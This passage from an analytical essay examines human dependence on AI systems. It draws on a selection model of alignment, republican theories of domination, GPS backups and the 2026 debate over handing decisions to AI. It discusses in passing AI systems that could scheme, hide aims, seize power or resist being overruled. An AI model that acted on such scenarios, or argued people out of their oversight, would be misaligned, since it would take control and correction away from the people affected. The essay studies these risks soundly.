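with f set to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. Here a is the AI systems' own capacity to restore copies, and h is people's. The formula applies when s is above one half. The term containing 1 − s reflects help that people give to the wrong copies, and the term containing a/h reflects the AI systems' ability to manage without people. The table shows some results when failures strike in 2% of cycles and helping uses up a tenth of a copy's resources.

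| Accuracy of people's help | AI's own restoration capacity, relative to people's | Share of copies that help people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 90% | None | 8% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
| 100% | One quarter | 0% |

Butler's conjecture therefore holds only under certain conditions. Even if AI systems depend on people for every repair, selection favours zero alignment once people get more than about one in seven of their decisions wrong. People can do better by also rewarding helpful copies in ordinary cycles. If they do so with perfect accuracy, and the reward at least makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours full alignment even among AI systems that can restore themselves.

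The same difficulty affects Hobbes's claim that rulers benefit from strong subjects. A ruler who needs people's labour has little reason to treat them well if they must work for him however he behaves. In year five, the city is in the same position as those subjects. It has to restart its only triage system after an outage, however the system behaved beforehand, so restarting it no longer rewards good service.

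Checking how AI systems behave also takes effort, and Lo and Zhao find that people may stop checking. If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, those who leave the checking to others get the same benefit with less effort. Selection then favours people who do not check, and both checking and alignment disappear.

In a separate part of the model, people choose between relying on AI and maintaining abilities that don't depend on it. These abilities are a disadvantage in normal times and help only when AI fails. Selection favours an independent share of the population equal to the chance of a failure in each human generation, divided by the size of that disadvantage. If the chance were 3% and the disadvantage 30%, a tenth of people would stay independent. Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to penalise AI systems is proportional to this share, so the more reliable AI becomes, the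 less control people keep. A city could lose control of its triage system in the same way if it decided how many reserve nurses to keep only by how often the system broke down.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and they have no data on how often the relevant failures occur. The model also lets copies in the same family behave differently, which spreads the family's risk. If all the copies acted alike, then even with perfectly accurate help, selection would stop favouring alignment once AI systems had about 0.6% of people's restoration capacity, instead of about 20%.

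Selection in the model can also be very slow. In simulations of what happens after people stop restricting AI, the AI population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run mix. Companies and governments take far less time to decide which systems to build, so they could reverse or cause a harmful trend much sooner.

### Freedom as non-domination

Elections, taxes and accurate rewards protect people by making harm less likely. Republicanism, an old tradition in political thought, holds that living under someone else's unchecked power is bad even if no harm follows. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles, so a subject is free as long as the ruler leaves him alone. Since the 1990s, the philosopher Philip Pettit has argued instead for a republican definition, which he first called "anti-power"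 and later "freedom as non-domination".

According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose can go where it likes, but only while the rider allows it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's comparison of freedom with open doors. The doors must be open, and there must also be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little difficulty or penalty. A tax law interferes with what citizens can do with their money, but it does not dominate them if they can effectively contest it.

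Frank Lovett gives dependence a larger role in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). In his account, a party dominates people when they depend on their relationship with it, it has more power than they do, and no effective rules constrain how it uses that power. Lovett measures dependence by the cost of exit, which is everything people expect to lose by leaving. In the hospital example, this cost rises from 10 units a year in year one to 40 in year five. Even with that much dependence, no one would dominate the city if the triage system obeyed every order and enforceable rules bound the supplier.

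### Sparrow on friendly superintelligence

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in almost every field. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, but Sparrow argues that people under a friendly one would be like the pets of a kind owner. The AI could interfere in their lives whenever it liked, and they would be safe only because it did not want to.

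Sparrow considers whether the system could avoid dominating people by asking what they want and then doing it. In Pettit's theory, a government must listen to its citizens, but it must also face a check on its power if it fails to convince them. The ultimate check is that they can overthrow it. Sparrow points out that people who write about superintelligence usually assume that nobody could limit its power in this way. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free citizens can look one another in the eye without having to bow and scrape. People who survived only because a machine allowed it would have a strong incentive to please it.

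Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it. He allows that people might sometimes be right to accept life as an AI system's pets, but he thinks they should see it as a threat.

The usual republican remedies for a domineering institution, such as limiting its mandate or replacing its officials, would be hard to apply to a superintelligence. If the domination comes from a gap in ability, any superintelligence would have the same advantage, whoever was formally in charge. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* therefore treats the meaning of "control" here as an open question, one that Pettit did not design his theory to answer.

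### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in roughly these steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. Therefore, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

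Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, using a philosophical conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. People could not overthrow such a God or meet him as equals, and his goodness would not give them control over what he did. So if the argument is sound, people should not want a good God to exist. Anyone who does want one has to reject a premise, and Luck rejects the first. He thinks people should want optimal freedom, the most freedom they can have while something can still stop them when stopping them is right.

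To support this, Luck describes a future in which a friendly superintelligence makes people rich and decadent, and they decide to attack other civilisations to protect their luxury. The attack goes ahead unless the system can act against their interests and stop them. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is better, even though the system dominates people in it. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy.

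The comparison will not persuade people who would rather there were no God. Others may see a difference between hoping that God exists and building a machine to take a similar role, since people would be responsible for the machine. Luck's account of optimal freedom does not need the comparison, and it gives a plausible reason to accept some losses of freedom. But it simply assumes that the ruler is aligned and interferes only when this is right. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet this standard.

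In his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke wrote that the English let their best kings freely use prerogative, the power to act for the public good without legal authority, because those kings used it well. He even granted that such "god-like" princes had some claim to absolute power. But their successors treated the same powers as theirs by right and used them for other purposes. Locke gave this as the explanation for a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties.

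AI systems, like rulers but unlike Luck's God, have successors. When the supplier updates the triage system, the new version takes over all the work that the hospitals gave to earlier versions because those versions had served them well. The board may have been right to trust the version it tested, but it cannot assume that the next version deserves the same powers.

### Whether a system that cannot want harm still dominates

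Sparrow's argument is easier to accept for a system that merely happens to be friendly than for one that can never want to harm people. He thinks that even a system guaranteed never to want this would dominate people, since it could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that people would stay free if the system's design made such wants impossible, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with one would count as an agent.

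Luck has a good answer to the doubt about agency. Most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. The practical doubt is more serious. Sparrow adds that fixed motives are also dangerous, because the system's fixed idea of people's interests could come to differ from what those people think their interests are.

Under Pettit's definition, the answer seems to depend on who decides what counts as harm. Suppose a triage system cannot aim to hurt a patient but acts on its own idea of his interests. It might send him for surgery he has refused, because it is confident that he is wrong. Pettit counts this kind of paternalism as domination, however good the motive. If the system could instead act only on the patient's own judgement of his interests, and he could contest its decisions, its power would not be arbitrary by Pettit's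 definition, so it would not dominate him.

If the supplier made the system unable to want to harm the patient, and only the supplier can remove that restriction, the patient is safe from the system only as long as the supplier leaves it in place. In later work, Pettit judges domination by whether the person affected controls the interference. By that standard, a system that cannot want to harm people still dominates them if they have no control over what it does to them.

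### Possibility and probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject this emphasis on what a powerful party could do. They hold that a slave is unfree because the master is likely to interfere. As Goldwater explains in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, they accept that the slave's unfreedom is then a matter of fact and probability and doesn't follow from the idea of slavery. Pettit thinks this misses what is wrong with having a master. If Carter and Kramer are right, an AI system that was certain never to interfere would take away no freedom.

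*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit might have to concede that power over people does not limit their freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. This concession would help defenders of friendly AI only where people regard the AI's power that way, and an AI system able to shape their opinions could lead them to do so.

Lovett and Pettit accept that no protection can rule out interference completely. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, they argue that protections should make interference as unlikely as possible in every scenario where one party has the power to interfere, including scenarios, however improbable, in which that party wants to interfere.

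Suppose one triage system has a 1% chance of wanting to harm the city, and nobody could stop it. Another has a 50% chance of wanting to, but people would stop it 98% of the time. The chance of harm is 1% in both cases, so the city should be indifferent between them if only that probability counts. Pettit would prefer the system that people can usually stop.

The city also has a safety reason to prefer the system that people can stop, because it may have misjudged a system's motives. If bad motives are ten times as likely as the city thought, the system that nobody can stop has a 10% chance of harming it. The chance of harm from the system that people can stop cannot rise above 2%, however bad its motives. The city may also have misjudged how often people would succeed in stopping that system, but it can practise stopping it.

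Giving people control over an AI system can prevent the system from dominating them but still leave some of them under the power of others. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. If a majority of residents could overrule the triage system, a patient with an unpopular disease would depend on the majority's goodwill. Courts and patients' rights could reduce this danger, but someone would have to enforce them.

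### Safety and freedom

People who object to dependence on AI often conflate two complaints. One is about safety, that dependence makes harm more likely or harder to undo. The other is that depending on another's goodwill is a loss of freedom, even if no harm ever results. Evidence about faults, outages and repairs is relevant to safety, but it does not settle the complaint about freedom, because a system with a perfect record would still have the same power over the people who depend on it.

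| Situation | Does dependence make harm likelier or harder to undo? | Does the system dominate people, on Pettit's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned by stipulation, and nobody can overrule it | Not through its choices, though outages remain | Yes |
| Aligned on the evidence, and nobody can overrule it | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned on the evidence and obedient, but people have no alternative | Yes | Not if they can direct it without switching it off |
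| Aligned on the evidence and obedient, and people have a good alternative | Much less | No |

In year five, the hospitals have an obedient system but no alternative to it. The board keeps some control because it can order the system to rank elderly patients higher. It would have little control if it could only order the system to shut down.

The complaints also have different remedies. Better tests and faster repairs would make the hospitals safer without giving patients more say. A right to contest the system's rankings would give patients more freedom but would not keep the wards running during an outage. Someone who accepts Luck's view might trade some freedom for better care while still insisting that the hospitals be able to correct the system.

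A loss of freedom can still make people less safe. Sparrow expects people to pander to a machine that has power over them. If nurses were afraid to displease such a machine, they might stop reporting its faults.

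## What counts as a viable alternative and when to give one up

A viable alternative is a person, institution or other system that could take over a function in time and do it well enough. If a hospital had to switch off its triage system, its board might count on written procedures, a contract with a second supplier and a few nurses who remember working without it, but any of these might fail in practice. The board can use five tests to check whether it has a viable alternative.

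### Five tests

The alternative needs enough capacity to do the necessary work to a tolerable standard. This is often less work than the AI system does. For example, a few nurses who can pick out the most urgent patients may prevent most of the deaths, even if everyone else waits longer than usual.

A viable alternative must also start soon enough. A pharmacy with a week's stock can go several days without placing an order, so a clerk who needs two days to relearn drug ordering is a viable alternative. A nurse who needs two days to relearn triage is not, because someone has to sort a crowded waiting room within minutes.

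The alternative must be independent of the fault that people want to correct, so it can be viable for one fault but not for another. For example, a list of patients that the system printed last night will still be usable during a power cut, but if the system ranks elderly patients too low, the list will too.

Someone must be able to judge when to use the alternative without relying on the system's own account. A reader commenting online on Kokotajlo's essay on handoff suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for a situation in which a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI system's briefings. A hospital director in that position could have a full reserve of nurses and never see a reason to call them in.

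Finally, that person needs the authority to act, or quick access to someone who has it. Colleagues of the surgeon Ian Paterson recognised that he was operating badly years before his employers stopped him.

An alternative must pass all five tests to be viable, so a board can be fairly confident that it passes each one and still be wrong about its viability. If an alternative had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would have only a 59% chance of passing all five.

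### Four candidates

The hospitals could fall back on human staff, an earlier version of the same model, a rival AI system or simpler software.

| | Human staff | Earlier version | Rival AI system | Simpler software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Urgent cases, or everything at a high cost | Nearly everything | Everything | Clear-cut cases |
| Start-up time | Minutes if in practice, years if not | Hours or days | Weeks or months, unless already connected | Minutes if installed |
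| Independence | Good, unless the system trained them | Good only for faults that an update introduced | Uncertain | Good |
| Judging when to switch | Staff can do this themselves | Needs skilled staff | Needs skilled staff | Needs skilled staff |
| Authority to switch | Hospital | Often the supplier | Hospital, if the contract allows | Hospital |

Human staff are the only alternative that can also judge when to switch. They are expensive and slow to replace once they leave. They also become less independent if they learn triage from the system, because they may come to regard its mistakes as good practice.

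An earlier version is cheap and quick to restore, as OpenAI showed when it rolled back GPT-4o. But restoring one doesn't help with a fault that was there from the start, and the hospitals can't restore a version that the supplier has deleted. They could ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions running for a set period.

A rival system may share the fault if its developer trained it in a similar way. The city can check this by running both systems on last year's patients and asking experienced nurses to review the results. If each system misjudges 5% of patients and the systems' errors are unrelated, both will misjudge about one patient in 400. If both misjudge one in 40, the rival is a much weaker alternative than it looks. Some of the overlap will come from patients who are hard for anyone to judge, so the nurses should also note which cases they found hard.

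Simpler software could be a program that adds up points for a patient's pulse, breathing and temperature. A nurse can check its sums by hand, and it cannot pick up a hidden aim in training because it isn't trained. It will miss seriously ill patients whose readings look normal. It might still be the best backup for a hospital that cannot afford many experienced nurses, since it could sort the obvious cases and leave the rest to the nurses the hospital has.

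### How the United States closed LORAN-C

Satellite navigation is a real example of a benign system whose users gave up their alternatives. It has no aims, so it cannot be misaligned, and the main worries are outages and interference. The example can therefore show what happens to alternatives while a system works well, but not whether people would tolerate a misaligned one.

Before the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite system, many ships and aircraft navigated with LORAN-C, a network of powerful radio transmitters on land. A receiver calculated its position from small differences in the arrival times of their pulses. GPS was more accurate and covered the whole world, and its receivers became cheap, so most users switched.

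According to NCSLI Measure's *The End of an Era* (2010), LORAN-C cost less than $40 million a year to run, about a fifth of the cost of launching one GPS satellite. In late 2006, a panel led by Bradford Parkinson, a principal designer of GPS, unanimously recommended completing an upgraded version called eLoran and keeping it as the national backup for 20 years. The Department of Homeland Security endorsed LORAN-C as a backup in 2008, then removed its funding from the next year's budget proposal. Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009) put the expected saving at $36 million in the first year and $190 million over five years. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) called the larger figure dubious because it left out the cost of demolishing the stations and cleaning up the sites.

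Congress allowed LORAN-C to be closed only if the Coast Guard certified that this would not make navigation at sea less safe and the department certified that the country did not need the network as a backup for GPS. Both did so, and the Coast Guard began switching off its 24 stations on 8 February 2010. In its notice, *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), the Coast Guard argued that transport users had enough other navigation aids. But the department had not finished studying whether other critical services needed a single national backup for precise time signals. The Coast Guard wrote that keeping LORAN-C on the air was "not necessary to advance this evaluation". This was true, but if the study found that the country did need a backup, someone would have to rebuild the network.

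A December 2018 law required the Secretary of Transportation to establish a land-based backup for GPS timing if Congress provided the money, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a page on the US government's GPS website. *GPS Backup at Home* (2026), a column republished by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for such backups, still called for a national one.

The closure was not obviously a mistake. Few people still owned a LORAN receiver, so the network would have failed the capacity test for most users even with every transmitter running. Manufacturers would not build eLoran receivers until the government committed to the system, and without receivers it was hard to show that the system was useful. The campaigners also concede that interference has not yet become a huge problem in the United States. If the closure has kept saving about $38 million a year, it has saved the country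 roughly $600 million so far.

### What an outage would cost Britain

The UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) estimates that losing all satellite navigation would cost the country about £1.4 billion in a day and £7.6 billion in a week. It also estimates that satellite navigation provides a yearly benefit of £13.6 billion, compared with never having adopted it. Subtracting one week's share of that benefit from the £7.6 billion gives a rough estimate of the withdrawal loss.

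| | Benefit in an ordinary week | Loss in a week without signals | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | £4 million | £4 million | Under £1 million |
| Roads | £109 million | £1,660 million | £1,551 million |
| Emergency services | £111 million | £3,534 million | £3,423 million |
| Whole economy | £261 million | £7,644 million | £7,383 million |

For the whole economy, the withdrawal loss is about 28 times the benefit, compared with three times in the invented hospital example. Aviation has almost no withdrawal loss because crewed aircraft carry other navigation equipment. Stock exchanges would lose nothing in a week because they have their own accurate clocks. Ports would lose £1.3 billion because their automatic cranes would stop and the ports have no other way to operate them.

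The comparison is rough because the economists measured benefits and losses against different baselines and did not quantify the benefit to ports. A sudden one-week outage also does more harm per day than a long one that gives people time to adapt. The difference between aviation and the ports is more reliable than the national ratio, and it suggests that keeping an alternative matters more than how heavily people use the system.

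The same analysis considers going back to paper maps and sextants, and warns that people's skills and equipment for this "have been degraded or lost".

### Teaching the stars again

The US Navy stopped teaching one such skill, celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars), and later brought it back. The Naval Academy, its officer college, dropped its course in 1998, and the Navy ended training in the fleet in 2006. The Navy resumed teaching ship navigators in 2011, and the Academy followed in 2015, mainly out of concern about cyberattacks. An Academy instructor said the trouble with relying on computers was that "there's no backup" (*In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

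The Academy had kept its sextants, but it also needed people who could teach celestial navigation. A private foundation that tried to preserve the skill had disbanded in 2002 after its old navigators died, but the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared his materials. The Navy would have had a harder job if every college had dropped the subject at once.

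The revived training lasts only three hours, according to *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015), whereas students once took a full course. The U.S. Navy says nearly 600 students a year also get some exposure to celestial navigation on summer training voyages. Even a skilled navigator can fix a ship's position this way only to within about a mile and a half, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog. Celestial navigation is therefore a viable alternative for only part of the job.

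### Building a new ground-based signal

Britain is now paying to rebuild an alternative to satellite navigation. *Prioritizing PNT* (Brammer, 2026), a presentation from the government office responsible for navigation and timing, reports that 97% of the country's critical infrastructure depends on satellite signals and that no alternative is ready to deploy. Planners must assume that the signals could disappear for at least 30 days, and must make any new system as independent of satellite navigation as possible. They therefore rejected buying into another satellite navigation service, as well as newer low-orbit satellites that take their timing from the existing ones. A solar storm could disrupt all of these together, just as one fault could affect several AI systems with similar training.

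eLoran does better on independence because it uses strong, low-frequency signals from the ground. ESA's *Final Presentation of UK Time Distribution (NAVISP EL3-017)* (2025) notes that it does not have the same vulnerabilities as satellite signals. Several countries never gave up the older technology. Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) lists China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Russia.

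The British plan also deals with authority. In October 2023 ministers announced a crisis plan for the government to activate if satellite signals fail and promised a proposal for eLoran, according to Hansard (2023), the record of Parliament. In November 2025 the government committed £71 million to begin work on eLoran, part of a £155 million package described in *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. The procurement notice on Find a Tender, the government's contracts website, lists planned contract dates of 30 April 2027 to 31 December 2030. If the work finishes on time, Britain will have a working alternative more than seven years after announcing the plan.

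The UK is also spending more on eLoran than an earlier study estimated. That study, quoted in RNTF's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017), estimated that reviving eLoran with three masts would cost £50 million over 15 years. The first £71 million already exceeds this, although the new network will have six sites, according to RNTF's *UK MOD moving on eLoran*. ADS Advance's *MoD awards £6m eLoran concept contract to Team Elaris* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence is paying a further £6 million to develop a version that troops can carry into the field.

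Even at the higher price, the alternative may be good value. Brammer puts funding for navigation and timing at more than £450 million between 2025 and 2030. The government's economists thought that suitable backups could cut the loss from a week's outage by almost half, or about £3.8 billion. On those figures, the spending pays for itself if the chance of such an outage during the equipment's life is above roughly 12%. This leaves out running costs, which would raise that threshold, and shorter outages, which would lower it.

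### The case for letting alternatives go

The strongest reason to give up an alternative is that the money could do more good elsewhere. LORAN-C was cheap for a national government, but it was on a list of cuts because it helped hardly anyone in an ordinary year. A hospital that pays twenty nurses to practise triage has less to spend on cancer treatment, and the patients who would have had that treatment matter as much as those a fault might harm. In the hospital example, a reserve that costs more than the break-even 1.75 units a year is not worth buying unless it also helps in outages or benefits other cities.

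Unused skills also decay, as the studies of doctors and students suggest, so the city may pay for a reserve that can't do the work. Such a reserve can be worse than none, because the board may take risks it would avoid if it knew it had no fallback. If the board won't pay for practice, it should at least admit that it has given up the alternative.

Another objection is that people may be worse at the job than the system they replace. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a pseudonymous essay for the research organisation Forethought, compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would make Carlsen play worse. Similarly, a nurse who overrules a good triage system whenever she disagrees with it will probably harm patients.

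The chess comparison is a good argument against letting people veto every decision, but a weaker one against keeping people in reserve. Nobody keeps a second player ready in case Carlsen starts losing on purpose or someone changes the rules without telling him, but a hospital has to consider similar faults in its AI system. The nurses only need to do better than the system when it is faulty, and to leave it alone the rest of the time.

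Finally, an organization that waits to give up its alternative may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Ryan Greenblatt argues in an essay for Redwood Research that avoiding deference to AI systems becomes increasingly uncompetitive as they improve. This is a serious problem for companies and armies, but less so for a city hospital, whose patients gain nothing if it outperforms the hospital in the next city.

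### Reversibility and drills

These reasons support keeping a small reserve more than they support keeping none, because some parts of an alternative take longer to rebuild than others. A hospital can buy desks in a week, but it may need two years to train nurses, and much longer if nobody is left to teach them. So when it cuts costs, it should give up the teachers last. In the hospital example, if keeping a few teachers cuts the training time from two years to six months, the loss from an immediate switch-off falls from 60 units to 15.

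People can also stop using an alternative without destroying it. In 2014 Congress temporarily barred the government from dismantling what remained of the LORAN stations. The transmitters were off, so they couldn't help in an emergency, but a station is easier to restart if its tower is still standing. The order of decisions also matters. The Coast Guard could have waited to start closing stations until the Department of Homeland Security finished its study of backups. Each year of waiting would have cost less than $40 million.

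Regular drills are the best way to ensure that a reserve works in practice. Suppose the hospitals run one shift a month without the AI system. With three shifts a day, that is 12 of the year's 1,095 shifts, or about 1%. If the nurses match the old arrangement, the city loses 0.11 units a year. If they are so out of practice that the wards fall to −30 on those shifts, it loses 0.44. These figures exclude the nurses' wages, but the loss from the drills is small compared with the value of an alternative that works.

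A well-designed drill can cover all five tests. It shows how many patients the nurses can handle and how soon they can begin. Inspectors can test judgement by adding errors to old cases and seeing whether the nurses notice. They can test authority by asking the night manager to order the switch without calling the director. To test independence, they need to disconnect everything that relies on the AI system, including the screens the nurses use to look up records. The hospital can leave the system running in the background to warn of dangerous mistakes, but staff may then relax because they know it is there.

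Britain is trying something similar for satellite navigation. Its defence scientists planned a war game for April 2026 to study how critical infrastructure would cope without the signals. A war game is cheaper and safer than switching the signals off, but it reveals only the weaknesses its players think of.

A board can reasonably give up an alternative once another one passes the five tests for the same faults. For example, the rota office can close if drills show that simple scheduling software can produce a workable staff rota. The board can also give up an alternative if residents no longer need the function, or if the alternative repeatedly fails drills and would cost more to fix than it is worth. A long run without trouble is weaker evidence, because a system with a rare fault would have the same record until the fault appeared.

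### The debate over handoff

In 2026, writers on AI safety argued about the same choice on a much larger scale. They asked whether people should hand the most important decisions to AI systems, and whether people could take those decisions back.

Kokotajlo distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions, and he expects the people in charge of powerful AI to mistime both. He thinks they will hand off trust too early, while the systems could still be dangerous, and decisions too late, keeping a human "in the loop" who mostly slows things down. For a time, AI systems could be powerful enough to take over but not be allowed to solve problems they could solve well. He is not confident in this forecast, and he accepts that people might have good reasons to hold on to decisions, because a system can be honest and obedient but have different goals.

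He also gives reasons why someone might hand off trust knowingly. For example, two countries in an arms race might not be able to rely on each other's promises but could rely on AI systems built to enforce an agreement. One critic replied that handing off trust is plausibly right at some point even if there is a serious chance the systems are scheming, because the other options could be worse. Another found the term hard to pin down, since a company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet few people would say its shareholders have handed off trust. The critic preferred to ask how much oversight there is and whether power lies with one AI system or several competing ones. These questions are closer to the five tests because they are about what people could do if something went wrong.

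In his essay, Greenblatt favours deferring to AI systems on managing the risks of AI if people are so rushed that they have no better choice, though he would much prefer more time. He wants the systems to deal with urgent dangers while "preserving option value" and leaving people in control of long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth. He would defer only to systems slightly above the minimum ability needed, roughly that of top human experts, because weaker systems are easier to oversee, less likely to scheme, and less able to seize power if they do.

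Greenblatt guesses that if the first systems are good enough, they have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over rivals. This assumes that people have chosen the first systems well. His plan does more to preserve people's option to choose different goals than their ability to do the work themselves. He expects human labour to become uncompetitive soon after the handoff, so people who wanted to change course would depend on AI systems for most of the work.

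Bentham's Bulldog is more enthusiastic about handoff, arguing that AI systems could become more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. On this view, the best systems to put in charge would reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. People should first have strong evidence that the systems are aligned, and should test them on lower-stakes work such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog also considers it risky to keep people in control, because human societies have often made terrible moral mistakes.

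Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that handoff is irreversible by arguing that human power can also lock in bad institutions for a very long time. This is true, but people who are still in charge can hand over later, whereas people who have handed over may be unable to take control back. The essay partly accepts this, since it recommends that an early handoff include a legal process for people to retake control, similar to a constitutional convention. Such a process would give the delegates authority, but not the skill to run an economy they had not run for fifty years, or even to tell whether the AI systems were running it badly.

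Cleo Nardo argues that a handoff of control to AI systems might well be reversed, perhaps because the systems decide to give control back. They might do this for security, because it is easier to steal a model and study how it will behave than to do the same to a human leader. Nardo concludes that people should not dismantle their decision-making institutions during the handoff. In Nardo's account, people would afterwards answer the systems' questions about human values and review their proposals.

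A commenter replied that keeping the institutions is probably not enough, because they can continue to exist formally while the people in them lose their competence. Reviewing someone else's plan gives people no practice in drawing up a plan, choosing under pressure or carrying a plan through. Reviewers could still sound competent long after losing the ability to do the work, and if the AI systems performed well, nothing would expose the loss. The commenter left open how to prevent this. Drills are a partial answer, but a parliament that practised governing without AI for one week a year would learn little about decisions that take a decade.

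The argument reached the heads of the AI companies in November 2026. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

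Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

People can become dependent on an AI system even if it only completes tasks and doesn't govern anyone. A passenger in a self-driving car hands over very few decisions, but she trusts the car with her life, and she has an alternative only if she can still drive or find someone who can. If everyone in a country stopped learning to drive, a fault in the cars could leave them stranded.
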